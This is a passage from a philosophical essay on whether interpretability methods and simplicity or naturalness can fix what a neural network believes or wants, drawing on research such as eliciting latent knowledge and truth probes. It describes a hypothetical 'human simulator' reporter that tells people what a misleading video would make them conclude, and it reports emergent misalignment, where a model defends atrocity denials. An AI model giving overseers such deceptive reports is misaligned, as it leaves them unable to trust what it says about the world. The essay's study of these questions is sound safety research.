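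This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights has no idea who gets the mango, so the ability must have come from training the map. (Of the fully trained models, only the two largest had learned the task.)

The experiments also give some hope of telling a good reading from a contrived one. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through its training. The most complex map, with eight layers, worked almost perfectly throughout. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training, and a linear map, which adds up activations with fixed weights, came close only in the fully trained model. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task. Even a flexible map had low accuracy on test sentences containing names it had not been trained on.

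Not every algorithm was easy to fit. On the task with two pairs, flexible maps did well in every layer of a small trained network and scored over 80 per cent on an untrained one. But the maps stayed near 50 per cent with an algorithm that only copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, probably because they were still too small. The maps were very hard to learn only for this algorithm, though Geiger and colleagues write as if this were true in general.

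### Every reading of a tiny network

Ties also occur without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could check a very large number of candidate explanations one by one. The simplest task was XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network they examined most closely had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

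They searched in two directions. From network to algorithm, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as "and" or "or". From algorithm to network, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' inner variables under interchange interventions. Ideally, each search would find a single result.

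| What might have been unique | What the search found |
|---|---|
| The part of the network that computes XOR | 85 perfect circuits |
| The gates that a circuit consists of | about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm that passes the interchange tests | both of the algorithms tested |
| The place where an algorithm is carried out | 159 perfect matches, for the two algorithms together |

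An invented example shows how we can read a single neuron as two different logic gates. Suppose the neuron adds up two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we draw the line between 0 and 1, the neuron computes "at least one input is 1". If we draw it between 1 and 2, the neuron computes "both inputs are 1". Often the rest of the circuit rules out one of these readings. But suppose two other neurons compute "both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". Those two already determine the XOR of the inputs, so the circuit makes sense whichever way we read the first neuron.

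As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. The median number of matches found by starting from the algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some differences between readings are harmless if we want to know what a system believes. Two readings that locate the same algorithm in different neurons still attribute the same steps to the network. A disagreement over whether a neuron stands for "at least one" or "both" is more serious, because the two readings give the neuron different contents.

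It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models, because nobody can carry out the full search on one. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of readings fell, though with no clear further drop after four gates. A language model uses the same neurons for many tasks, which may also reduce the number of readings. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

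Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. They also ask whether we need a single explanation if several let us predict and control the network equally well. Prediction and control may be enough for an engineer, but an interpretationist who thinks that the network's inner workings help determine what it believes can accept several explanations only if they agree about its beliefs.

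### How much is this like reshuffling Paris and Lyon?

The permuted interpretation of "Paris" kept every sentence's truth conditions by changing the predicates to match the names. An unrestricted alignment map similarly changes which activations count as which variable until the algorithm's predictions come true. In both cases the rival readings agree about everything the system outputs, and the fit comes entirely from the freedom to choose the translation. The theorem is even more like the method that made "Vulcan" refer to a teapot, since it requires little more than a large enough network, just as that method required only enough objects.

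The philosophers Putnam and John Searle had already argued that, under loose enough rules, we could describe a physical system as running almost any program. Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also cause one another to change in the way the program requires. Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the contrived interpretations meet this causal requirement too.

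Contrived alignment maps are easier to catch in practice than permuted interpretations, for two reasons. The permutation takes one line to state, while a perfect alignment map for the wrong algorithm has no comparably short description. The permuted interpretation also covers every new sentence automatically. A perfect alignment map would cover every possible input too, but the approximations that people have trained broke down on unfamiliar names.

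The other difference is that Sutter and colleagues keep the network's inputs and outputs fixed and reinterpret only what happens between them, so their theorem doesn't let us reinterpret an answer about Paris as an answer about Lyon. Conversely, finding the one true algorithm would not rule out the permuted interpretation. Even if everybody agreed that a model finds a capital by looking up a stored item for the country, we could still reshuffle what the stored items refer to without changing the lookup. A good rule about alignment maps would therefore solve only part of the problem of content.

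### A circuit and its translation

Geiger and colleagues explain why such a rule is hard to state. In the task with two pairs, one circuit computes FIRST and SECOND, then derives the final result, ANSWER, from them. Another circuit computes FIRST, and computes ANSWER directly from all four inputs. This second circuit has no component for SECOND, but a translation can define SECOND from FIRST and ANSWER, because SECOND is true exactly when the other two agree. Under this translation, the second circuit runs the first circuit's algorithm.

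This has the same structure as green and grue. ANSWER is "FIRST and SECOND agree", and SECOND is "FIRST and ANSWER agree", so each definition is as short as the other, and counting connectives cannot tell us which variable is basic. But circuits have something that a list of colour words lacks, which is wiring. Suppose we want to make FIRST false and leave SECOND alone. In the first circuit, we fix one component. In the second, we have to fix one component and also rewire another, so that it depends only on c and d. The translation is legitimate, but it makes a simple change complicated. (This assumes that we have counted the components correctly, and someone who favours odd components will count differently.)

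Geiger and colleagues mention that one could exclude contrived translations with "a metaphysically weighty notion of 'naturalness'", which would be close to what Lewis did for reference. They are inclined instead to allow any translation in the definition of running an algorithm, since even a contrived one correctly describes how to control the network. But they think a contrived translation lacks explanatory value. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If we explain this by saying that the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows. If we say instead that the child uses a lookup table, we have no reason to expect that.

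Geiger and colleagues say that a good explanation suits the interests and limitations of the people who use it. This is a sensible account of good explanation, but if the best explanation in this sense determined what a network represents, then what it represents might depend on who was asking. Lewis wanted naturalness to be objective in order to prevent this.

### Straight lines

In practice, most researchers restrict the maps, usually to linear ones like the map from u and v to p and q. They justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each piece of information along particular directions in its activation space, so that a weighted sum of activations can recover it. Linear methods have found variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and much else, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a causally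 active variable non-linearly.

Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol and whose order of magnitude encoded its place in the list, so no fixed direction stands for "the third symbol". Other researchers found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Whether these shapes count against the linear representation hypothesis depends on how one states it. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn hold that a linear feature may have several dimensions as long as features combine by addition and scaling, and a circle of weekdays can meet that condition.

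The way networks compute justifies the restriction. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can use linearly stored information directly. To use information that only the eight-layer map could extract, the network would itself need something like that map.

But the restriction can also make the evidence circular. Earlier experiments with linear maps had suggested that a small network trained on the task with two pairs represented the result of each comparison in its early layers but largely lost it in later ones. When Sutter and colleagues allowed flexible maps, this difference between layers disappeared. Either the flexible maps produced a false match or the linear maps had missed something, and the accuracy scores alone cannot show which. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear maps were closer to the truth, but admit that they cannot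 justify this formally. They see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, just as Williams left open how to weigh fit against eligibility.

Requiring linearity would not have helped with the tiny XOR networks, because the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted used the neurons' raw activations, with only a threshold separating high from low.

### Sparse features and single neurons

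Even among linear readings, there are infinitely many directions to choose from. One option is to use the network's own neurons. For years this looked hopeless, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and began to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations. It describes each pattern of activations as a sum of "features" from a long list, and its training favors descriptions in which few features are active at once.

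Sparsity alone is a weak guide, however. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and most other popular methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against a definite alternative.

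In late 2026, several researchers argued that the neurons had always been readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examined the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. By his rough estimate, 90 per cent of these have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found fewer than 2 per cent of neurons interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and thinks the field misread the early examples.

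Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

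*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron made "John" more likely as the next word. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

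These findings have limits. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong contributor inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a complete account of even one step gets longer as models grow. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

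### The network's own units

Neurons are more plausibly part of the network itself than most other units are. A network applies its non-linear step to each neuron separately, so a rotated set of axes would not play the same role. This gives an interpreter a plausible canonical language, which was missing in the case of shoes. An alignment map defines an algorithm's variables in terms of activations, and researchers can measure its complexity. Someone who, like Crazy Cate, preferred to start from scrambled activations could not point to any step in the network's arithmetic that uses them.

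Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful if its steps match the network's layer-by-layer activations and not just its outputs. This is the right goal, but matching an algorithm's steps to a network's activations requires a translation, and the theorem shows that one exists for every algorithm that solves the task. Faithfulness can therefore exclude contrived readings only once we have decided which translations to allow.

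The best evidence that simple maps reveal something about the network is that a linear map does badly on a random model but starts to work well as the model learns. If simplicity were only a matter of the researcher's taste, we would have no reason to expect this change. The result also gives some support to the engineer's guess that training tends to produce natural contents, though it comes from one task and one family of small models.

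Geiger and colleagues propose a related test. A reading that uses units native to the system should keep working on inputs that nobody used to find it. The maps that failed on new names rightly fail this test. It is an excellent evidential tie-breaker, but it cannot be the whole of a constitutive one, because the perfect map in the theorem covers all possible inputs, including every name that anyone might try. Requiring a good reading to survive further training of the network does not solve this problem. The theorem also applies to the retrained network, so an interpreter can switch to a new map, much as the patched 2050 reading switched cities. To rule this out, we have to say that a gerrymandered translation is wrong even when it never fails.

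The network's arithmetic may determine which units to interpret, but people still decide what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and he acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one counts such cases. Tigges and colleagues try to reduce the role of judgment by grouping a neuron's activations according to which other neurons cause them and which ones they affect. This can show that two activations play the same part in the network, but not what they represent. For example, the neuron that makes "John" more likely might stand for the word or for whoever bears the name, and its connections to other neurons are the same on both readings.

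## Can simplicity or naturalness settle what a model believes or wants?

A researcher could know what every neuron in a model does and still not know what the model believes. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" would be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because believing there has been an earthquake is very different from wanting one.

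An interpreter needs some way to get from a network's computations to its beliefs and desires. AI researchers have looked for the simplest interpretation, or for one that is logically consistent, and have found much the same ties between interpretations as philosophers did.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the video so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then choose a plan whose predicted video looks good. But some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake screen in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have kept track of the theft, so it seems to know something the people watching do not.

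One could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's inner states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- **The direct translator** finds the inner states that concern the diamond and reports what they represent.
- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would conclude.

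They disagree only when the camera footage is misleading, and nobody can label those cases reliably. If the people labeling the easy cases make mistakes, the simulator even does better in training because it copies them.

The two reporters are tied on the evidence gathered, which is different from two interpretations of the predictor being tied on all the facts. Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor knows where the diamond is, and ask whether some penalty during training would produce the translator. The natural first idea is to penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours.

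The trouble is that the dictionary can grow. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits, and the dictionary takes 300,000 bits for each layer of concepts between ours and the predictor's. If we think in terms of solid objects and the predictor thinks in terms of atoms, with molecules in between, there are two steps and the dictionary takes 600,000 bits. If two further layers separate us from the predictor, it takes 1.2 million, and the penalty now favours the simulator. The figures are invented, but the structure is the one that Christiano and colleagues describe: the simulator's length depends only on the human model, whereas the translator's has no obvious upper limit. (They concede that physics itself has only so many layers, and worry more about messier mismatches.)

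The interpretation in terms of numbers won in the same way in Williams's Pythagorean worlds. In both cases, a rival interpretation of fixed complexity wins once the correct interpretation becomes complex enough, even though nothing about dogs or diamonds has changed.

Christiano and colleagues also considered limiting the reporter's computing time. This looks more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work, and they could not rule out that a clever choice of training cases would make it succeed. Another proposal was to penalise reporters that wait for the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. But if a thief disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens, so a bad reporter can answer early too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK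 prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A simulator can get this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video.

Naturalness seems to do better here. "The diamond is in the room" is surely more natural than "a person who watched the video would conclude that the diamond is in the room", whose definition contains the first and adds people, watching and concluding. But naturalness ranks what the two reporters' answers are about, while the complexity penalty measures how much machinery it takes to get the answers out of the predictor, and a natural content may need a lot of machinery. Training can penalise the machinery, but it can't favour more natural contents unless somebody builds in a ranking of them.

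### Looking for consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without using any human answers. They reasoned that a representation of truth must assign opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, and that few other features of a network should do this.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes each one out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the last word itself doesn't give the game away. Then they train a probe, a small separate model that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. Write p⁺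 for the probability it gives to the "Yes" version of a question and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5, because a probe that always output 0.5 would also make the first term zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
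|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To answer a question, the researchers averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checked whether the result exceeded 0.5. Across five models, this method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own (calibrated) outputs and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct answers. When the researchers added a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy stayed above 82 per cent. The method therefore seemed able to distinguish what a model knows from what it outputs.

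The table's first and last rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss does not distinguish a truth detector from a falsehood detector. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, and suggested that conjunctions could in principle show which labelling is right. That makes sense, because swapping true and false throughout makes "and" behave like "or".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem extends to any property that a question either has or lacks. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0. Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the second term is also 0, and the probe achieves the lowest possible loss.

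Suppose the property is having an even number of letters. The probe then outputs "yes" for "Is Paris in Spain?", which has 14 letters, and "no" for "Is Paris in France?", which has 15. Both outputs are wrong, even though the probe has complete confidence in them and a loss of zero.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Given any probe and any way of sorting questions into yes and no, we can flip the probe's two probabilities wherever its answer disagrees with the sorting. The new probe gives the answers we chose and has the same loss as the old one, once we correct a slight bias towards low probabilities in the original loss formula.

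Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a proof that a perfect rival exists doesn't show that a probe will learn it. A linear probe may be unable to express the rival, and training may not find it. They tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each of a set of film reviews. Probes that had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance. Many of those trained by contrast-consistent search had instead learned to tell which word had been added, and two standard methods that ignore consistency did so reliably.

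They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, Alice's earlier answers showed that she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the consistency probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies and the right answer for all other texts. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

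The probes in these experiments found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, and none of those features was gerrymandered like grue. Ending in "Banana" is easy to describe and a fairly natural property of a text, and a character's opinion is an ordinary thing to have beliefs about. A rule against gerrymandered contents would not have excluded either, and a rule favouring short descriptions might well have selected "Banana" over the sentiment of the film review. Farquhar and colleagues add that even "Alice's opinion" is a guess at what the probe found, because the feature might only track whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice in the prompt.

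### Four standards for a belief

Researchers now mostly train truth probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. This means relying on human answers, which researchers had hoped to avoid, and it raises the question of what else a representation must do to count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees.

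*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right where we would expect the model to know the answer. This is related to the principle of charity. Lewis asked for beliefs that are reasonable given the evidence, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this may be better philosophy, but truth is much easier to check. Accuracy alone is a weak test because the statements used have to be uncontroversial, and for such statements being true coincides with being accepted by scientists, or with being true and easy to verify online. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work, probes that had scored over 80 per cent on common facts scored between 40 and 60 per cent on sentences containing "not".

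*Coherence* requires the representation to respect logic and to survive rephrasing. If a probe indicates that a model believes the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also indicate that the model believes the dog is to the left of the cup. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a sentence is negated. But contrast-consistent search showed that coherence is easy to satisfy, and the beliefs of any sensible character are also coherent.

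*Uniformity* requires that one way of decoding work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The recent evidence is mixed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of several models. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers it got nearly all negated sentences wrong, marking "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. Perhaps it was detecting whether the city and the country go together, which is enough to identify true sentences when none contains "not".

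In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. For arithmetic, and for sentences that required counting cities, a usable direction appeared only in later layers, and the directions were less stable across layers. Asking the model to judge correctness changed the directions again. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are less universal than earlier work suggested. A direction found in a single layer may reflect only a passing stage of the computation.

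*Use* requires that the model rely on the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it starts to recommend a newspaper, that is evidence of use. A good probe score is not evidence of use. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares probes that recover a model's probabilities with probes that recover its policy for choosing among options. Better recovery of the policy went with better choices, but better recovery of the probabilities did not. The probes alone could not establish whether the probabilities had any causal effect on the choices, so the next step was to intervene on the probabilities.

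Recent work has also made progress on the difficulty with Alice, at least for characters the model plays. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical figures and generic people of past eras. Llama 3.3 took on a character's identity completely when prompted to. Yet training the model to answer in character barely changed how it scored falsehoods the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. Their scores rose by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When someone challenged such a claim, the model stood by it 14 per cent of the time.

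Training that produced emergent misalignment had a larger effect. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly much more widely. In such a model, the probe's scores for falsehoods about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the statements differ. Role-play also had some effect on the probe, which scored the character's falsehoods above other falsehoods on the same topics. Still, the probe scores and the behaviour changed together, which is better evidence than either alone that researchers can distinguish a model's own view from a part it is playing.

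Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track either coherence or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than belief. The second possibility is close to the text reading of the Paris model.

### Is uniformity eligibility under another name?

Uniformity and eligibility both count against interpretations that decode a model differently in different cases for no good reason. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model stored truth along one direction but reversed it for some subjects, that would count as two ways of decoding. The patched 2050 reading is also not uniform, because it takes the same inner state to stand for Paris in thoughts about 2049 and for Lyon in thoughts about 2050.

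But uniformity concerns how a model stores its beliefs, while eligibility concerns what those beliefs are about. A model could store "most experts accept this" along a single direction for every subject. That representation would be uniform, and it might also be accurate, coherent and in constant use. Conversely, a model might store ordinary beliefs about cities in one place and about numbers in another, in which case the contents would be natural but the storage would not be uniform.

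The permuted interpretation leaves every sentence's truth conditions unchanged, so a probe that sorts sentences into true and false cannot distinguish it from the usual interpretation. None of the four standards determines whether "Paris" refers to Paris or Lyon. This isn't a flaw in a test for beliefs about whole statements, but such a test shouldn't be expected to determine what individual words refer to.

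Uniformity also depends on a prior judgment about what counts as the same rule. Someone could define a decoding rule, "grue-decoding", that gives a direction one meaning before 2050 and another afterwards, and insist that this single rule applies uniformly to all dates. We can reply that it is really two rules only if we already distinguish natural rules from gerrymandered ones, which is the distinction uniformity was supposed to replace.

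Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because representations scattered in unpredictable places would be no use *to us*. Better instruments could reveal uniformity where today's probes find none. The requirement is sensible for measuring beliefs, and uniformity is a good evidential tie-breaker. But Lewis wanted a criterion that would hold whatever instruments people had, and improvements in probing technique cannot be part of what makes it true that a model has one belief rather than another.

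### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that the search for belief-like representations starts in the wrong place. They argue, as others have, that a probe meant to detect truth may instead detect what experts widely believe. They add that the usual standards cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that the client is innocent, and build a coherent case on that, without believing it. Acceptance guides action, extends to many subjects and has to be fairly consistent, so a representation of acceptance could be mistaken for one of belief.

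Belief responds to evidence and doesn't change when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance shifts with the stakes. To find out which one a model has, researchers would need to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what it does. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the prompt, the tools available to the model, the earlier conversation, and the model's training or standing instructions. They borrow an argument from neuroscience that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. People first noticed that birds fly by flapping their wings, and could then ask what feathers contribute.

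This is a strong argument about the order of research. Banana and shed probes look like truth probes until someone varies the text, and a direction found in one layer means little until we know what the model does with it. But internal methods may be less limited than Friedman and Duede suggest. Sturgeon and colleagues combined probes with challenges and follow-up questions, and intervening on an activation is itself a way of changing the circumstances.

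In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer one hidden number from a model's outputs, interpret it as the model's degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it predicts them well enough that Smolin and Wilder consider talk of belief useful. They also examine how far models comply with payoffs that the experimenters state. If a model does comply, the experimenter has fixed what is at stake and only needs to infer the probabilities, which removes much of the freedom that made Karl's umbrella so hard to interpret.

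Friedman and Duede think that researchers can pursue many practical questions about models without deciding whether the models have mental states. Interpretationists can't set that question aside, because they hold that facts about a model's behaviour and inner workings must determine what it believes and wants. But there is a proof that behaviour alone leaves what it wants almost completely undetermined.

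### Five accounts of a forgotten umbrella

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which fixes what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An interpreter sees the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

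Suppose Karl takes his umbrella when the forecast is for rain and leaves it at home when the forecast is dry. If he is late, he leaves it at home even when the forecast is for rain. Call this list of three situations and actions his routine. At least five pairs produce it:

| | What Karl wants | How Karl chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | An umbrella on wet days, free hands on dry ones | Does what serves his wants best, but forgets the umbrella when late |
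| Indifferent | Nothing: every action is worth 0 | Follows the routine whatever he wants |
| Greedy | To follow the routine: each action in it is worth 1, any other 0 | Does what serves his wants best |
| Anti-greedy | Not to follow the routine: each action in it is worth −1, any other 0 | Does what serves his wants worst |
| Reversed | Free hands on wet days, an umbrella on dry ones | Does what serves his wants worst, but forgets the umbrella when late |

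More observation won't help, because the routine already covers every situation in the example. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove more generally that *any* reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof uses a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward is.

Simplicity does not rule out such tricks. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs consist of the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum. If a person's policy takes 1,000 units to write down, these pairs might take 1,020. The sensible pair also has to specify which actions are mistakes, so it might take 1,300. The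 reversed pair changes two signs in the sensible one and might take 1,305.

All of this assumes a reasonable programming language. As with green and grue, an unreasonable one could give any pair we chose the shortest description.

In such a language, the degenerate pairs are provably nearly as short as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, and they defend this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's wants would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and change their minds about their own.

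I find the conjecture plausible but not compelling. The shortest description of what a person does may include what the person wants, in which case the sensible pair would be about as short as the degenerate ones. But simplicity still wouldn't pick out the sensible pair, because it would at best tie with the degenerate ones, and the reversed pair would be about as short too.

Naturalness does better than simplicity against some of these rivals. The greedy pair gives Karl a desire whose content is a miscellaneous list of actions, which for a real person would be astronomically long. A penalty on the length of the whole pair doesn't count against this, because the planner gets shorter by as much as the reward function gets longer. Eligibility scores only the contents of Karl's attitudes, so it counts heavily against the greedy pair, and against the anti-greedy pair for the same reason.

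Naturalness does not rule out the indifferent pair, which gives Karl no desires and hence no unnatural ones. Nor does it rule out the reversed pair, since wanting to be without an umbrella in the rain is odd but no more gerrymandered than wanting to have one. Lewis's principle of Rationalization excludes both, because on neither do Karl's wants give him a good reason to act as he does. But Rationalization alone would favor the greedy pair, on which Karl never makes a mistake and even leaving his umbrella behind is exactly what he wanted. The sensible pair survives only if we use both principles and allow Karl the occasional mistake.

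Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that an interpreter needs "normative assumptions" about which wants are plausible and which choices are reasonable, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People usually agree about each other's wants because they share such assumptions.

Their interpreter sees only behaviour, whereas *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), as its title indicates, also evaluates agents by their inner representations. Examining these could show whether an agent compares outcomes or just follows a stored routine, which would be evidence for or against the indifferent pair. It would help less with the reversed pair. If an agent computes a number for each option and picks the highest, an interpreter can call the number a value, or call it a cost and say that the agent seeks out costs. Engineers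 routinely switch between maximising a reward and minimising a loss without changing the arithmetic. "Value" is the right word only because of the principle that agents generally pursue what they want.

### Shortness and naturalness in the Paris example

The rivals in the Paris example show that an interpretation can have a short description without assigning natural contents. A program can define a trick once and reuse it, so the trick's definition adds to the length of the whole interpretation only once, however often the trick is applied. Williams's measure adds up the definitions of all the contents separately, so it counts the trick each time.

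Take the permuted interpretation, and suppose that it takes 50 symbols to describe the reshuffling of Paris, Lyon and France. A program that outputs the whole interpretation need only contain those 50 symbols once, plus an instruction to apply them throughout. If the model's language has 10,000 predicates, Williams's sum goes up by about 500,000. Both measures exclude the permuted interpretation, but shortness does so by a hair. (Both verdicts assume that the predicates have finite definitions and that the canonical language is Sandy's and not Cate's.)

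The original 2050 reading needs no tie-breaker because we can test it with the question about 2060. The patched version is the standard interpretation with an arbitrary date added, which makes it slightly longer and clearly less natural. Shortness and naturalness therefore both favor the standard interpretation, provided again that the canonical language has no grue-like words that express the switch without adding length.

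The patched text reading is much harder to exclude. On this reading, the model believes that writers it treats as reliable would write "Paris is the capital of France". An interpreter can specify that belief by quoting the sentence, without defining a city, a capital or France. The definition of a reliable writer is long, but a program needs it only once. The world reading has to define everything the model has beliefs about. Suppose this takes 10,000 concepts at 1,000 symbols each, or ten million symbols, while defining a reliable writer takes 100,000. The text reading is then far shorter, because it has to define the writers but not the world they describe. The human simulator could be shorter than the direct translator for the same reason.

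Whether naturalness reverses this verdict depends on whether we score whole beliefs or their parts. If we score whole beliefs, the world reading does much better. On the text reading, every belief must include the definition of the reliable writers, which adds 100,000 symbols each time, while on the world reading the belief that Paris is the capital of France needs definitions only for its own three or so concepts. If we score the parts, the text reading does better on nearly all of them. The inner state for "Paris" stands for a word on the text reading and a city on the world reading, and words have much shorter definitions in physical terms than cities. Neither score includes desires, on which the two readings also differ.

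## Whose standard of naturalness should apply to an AI system?

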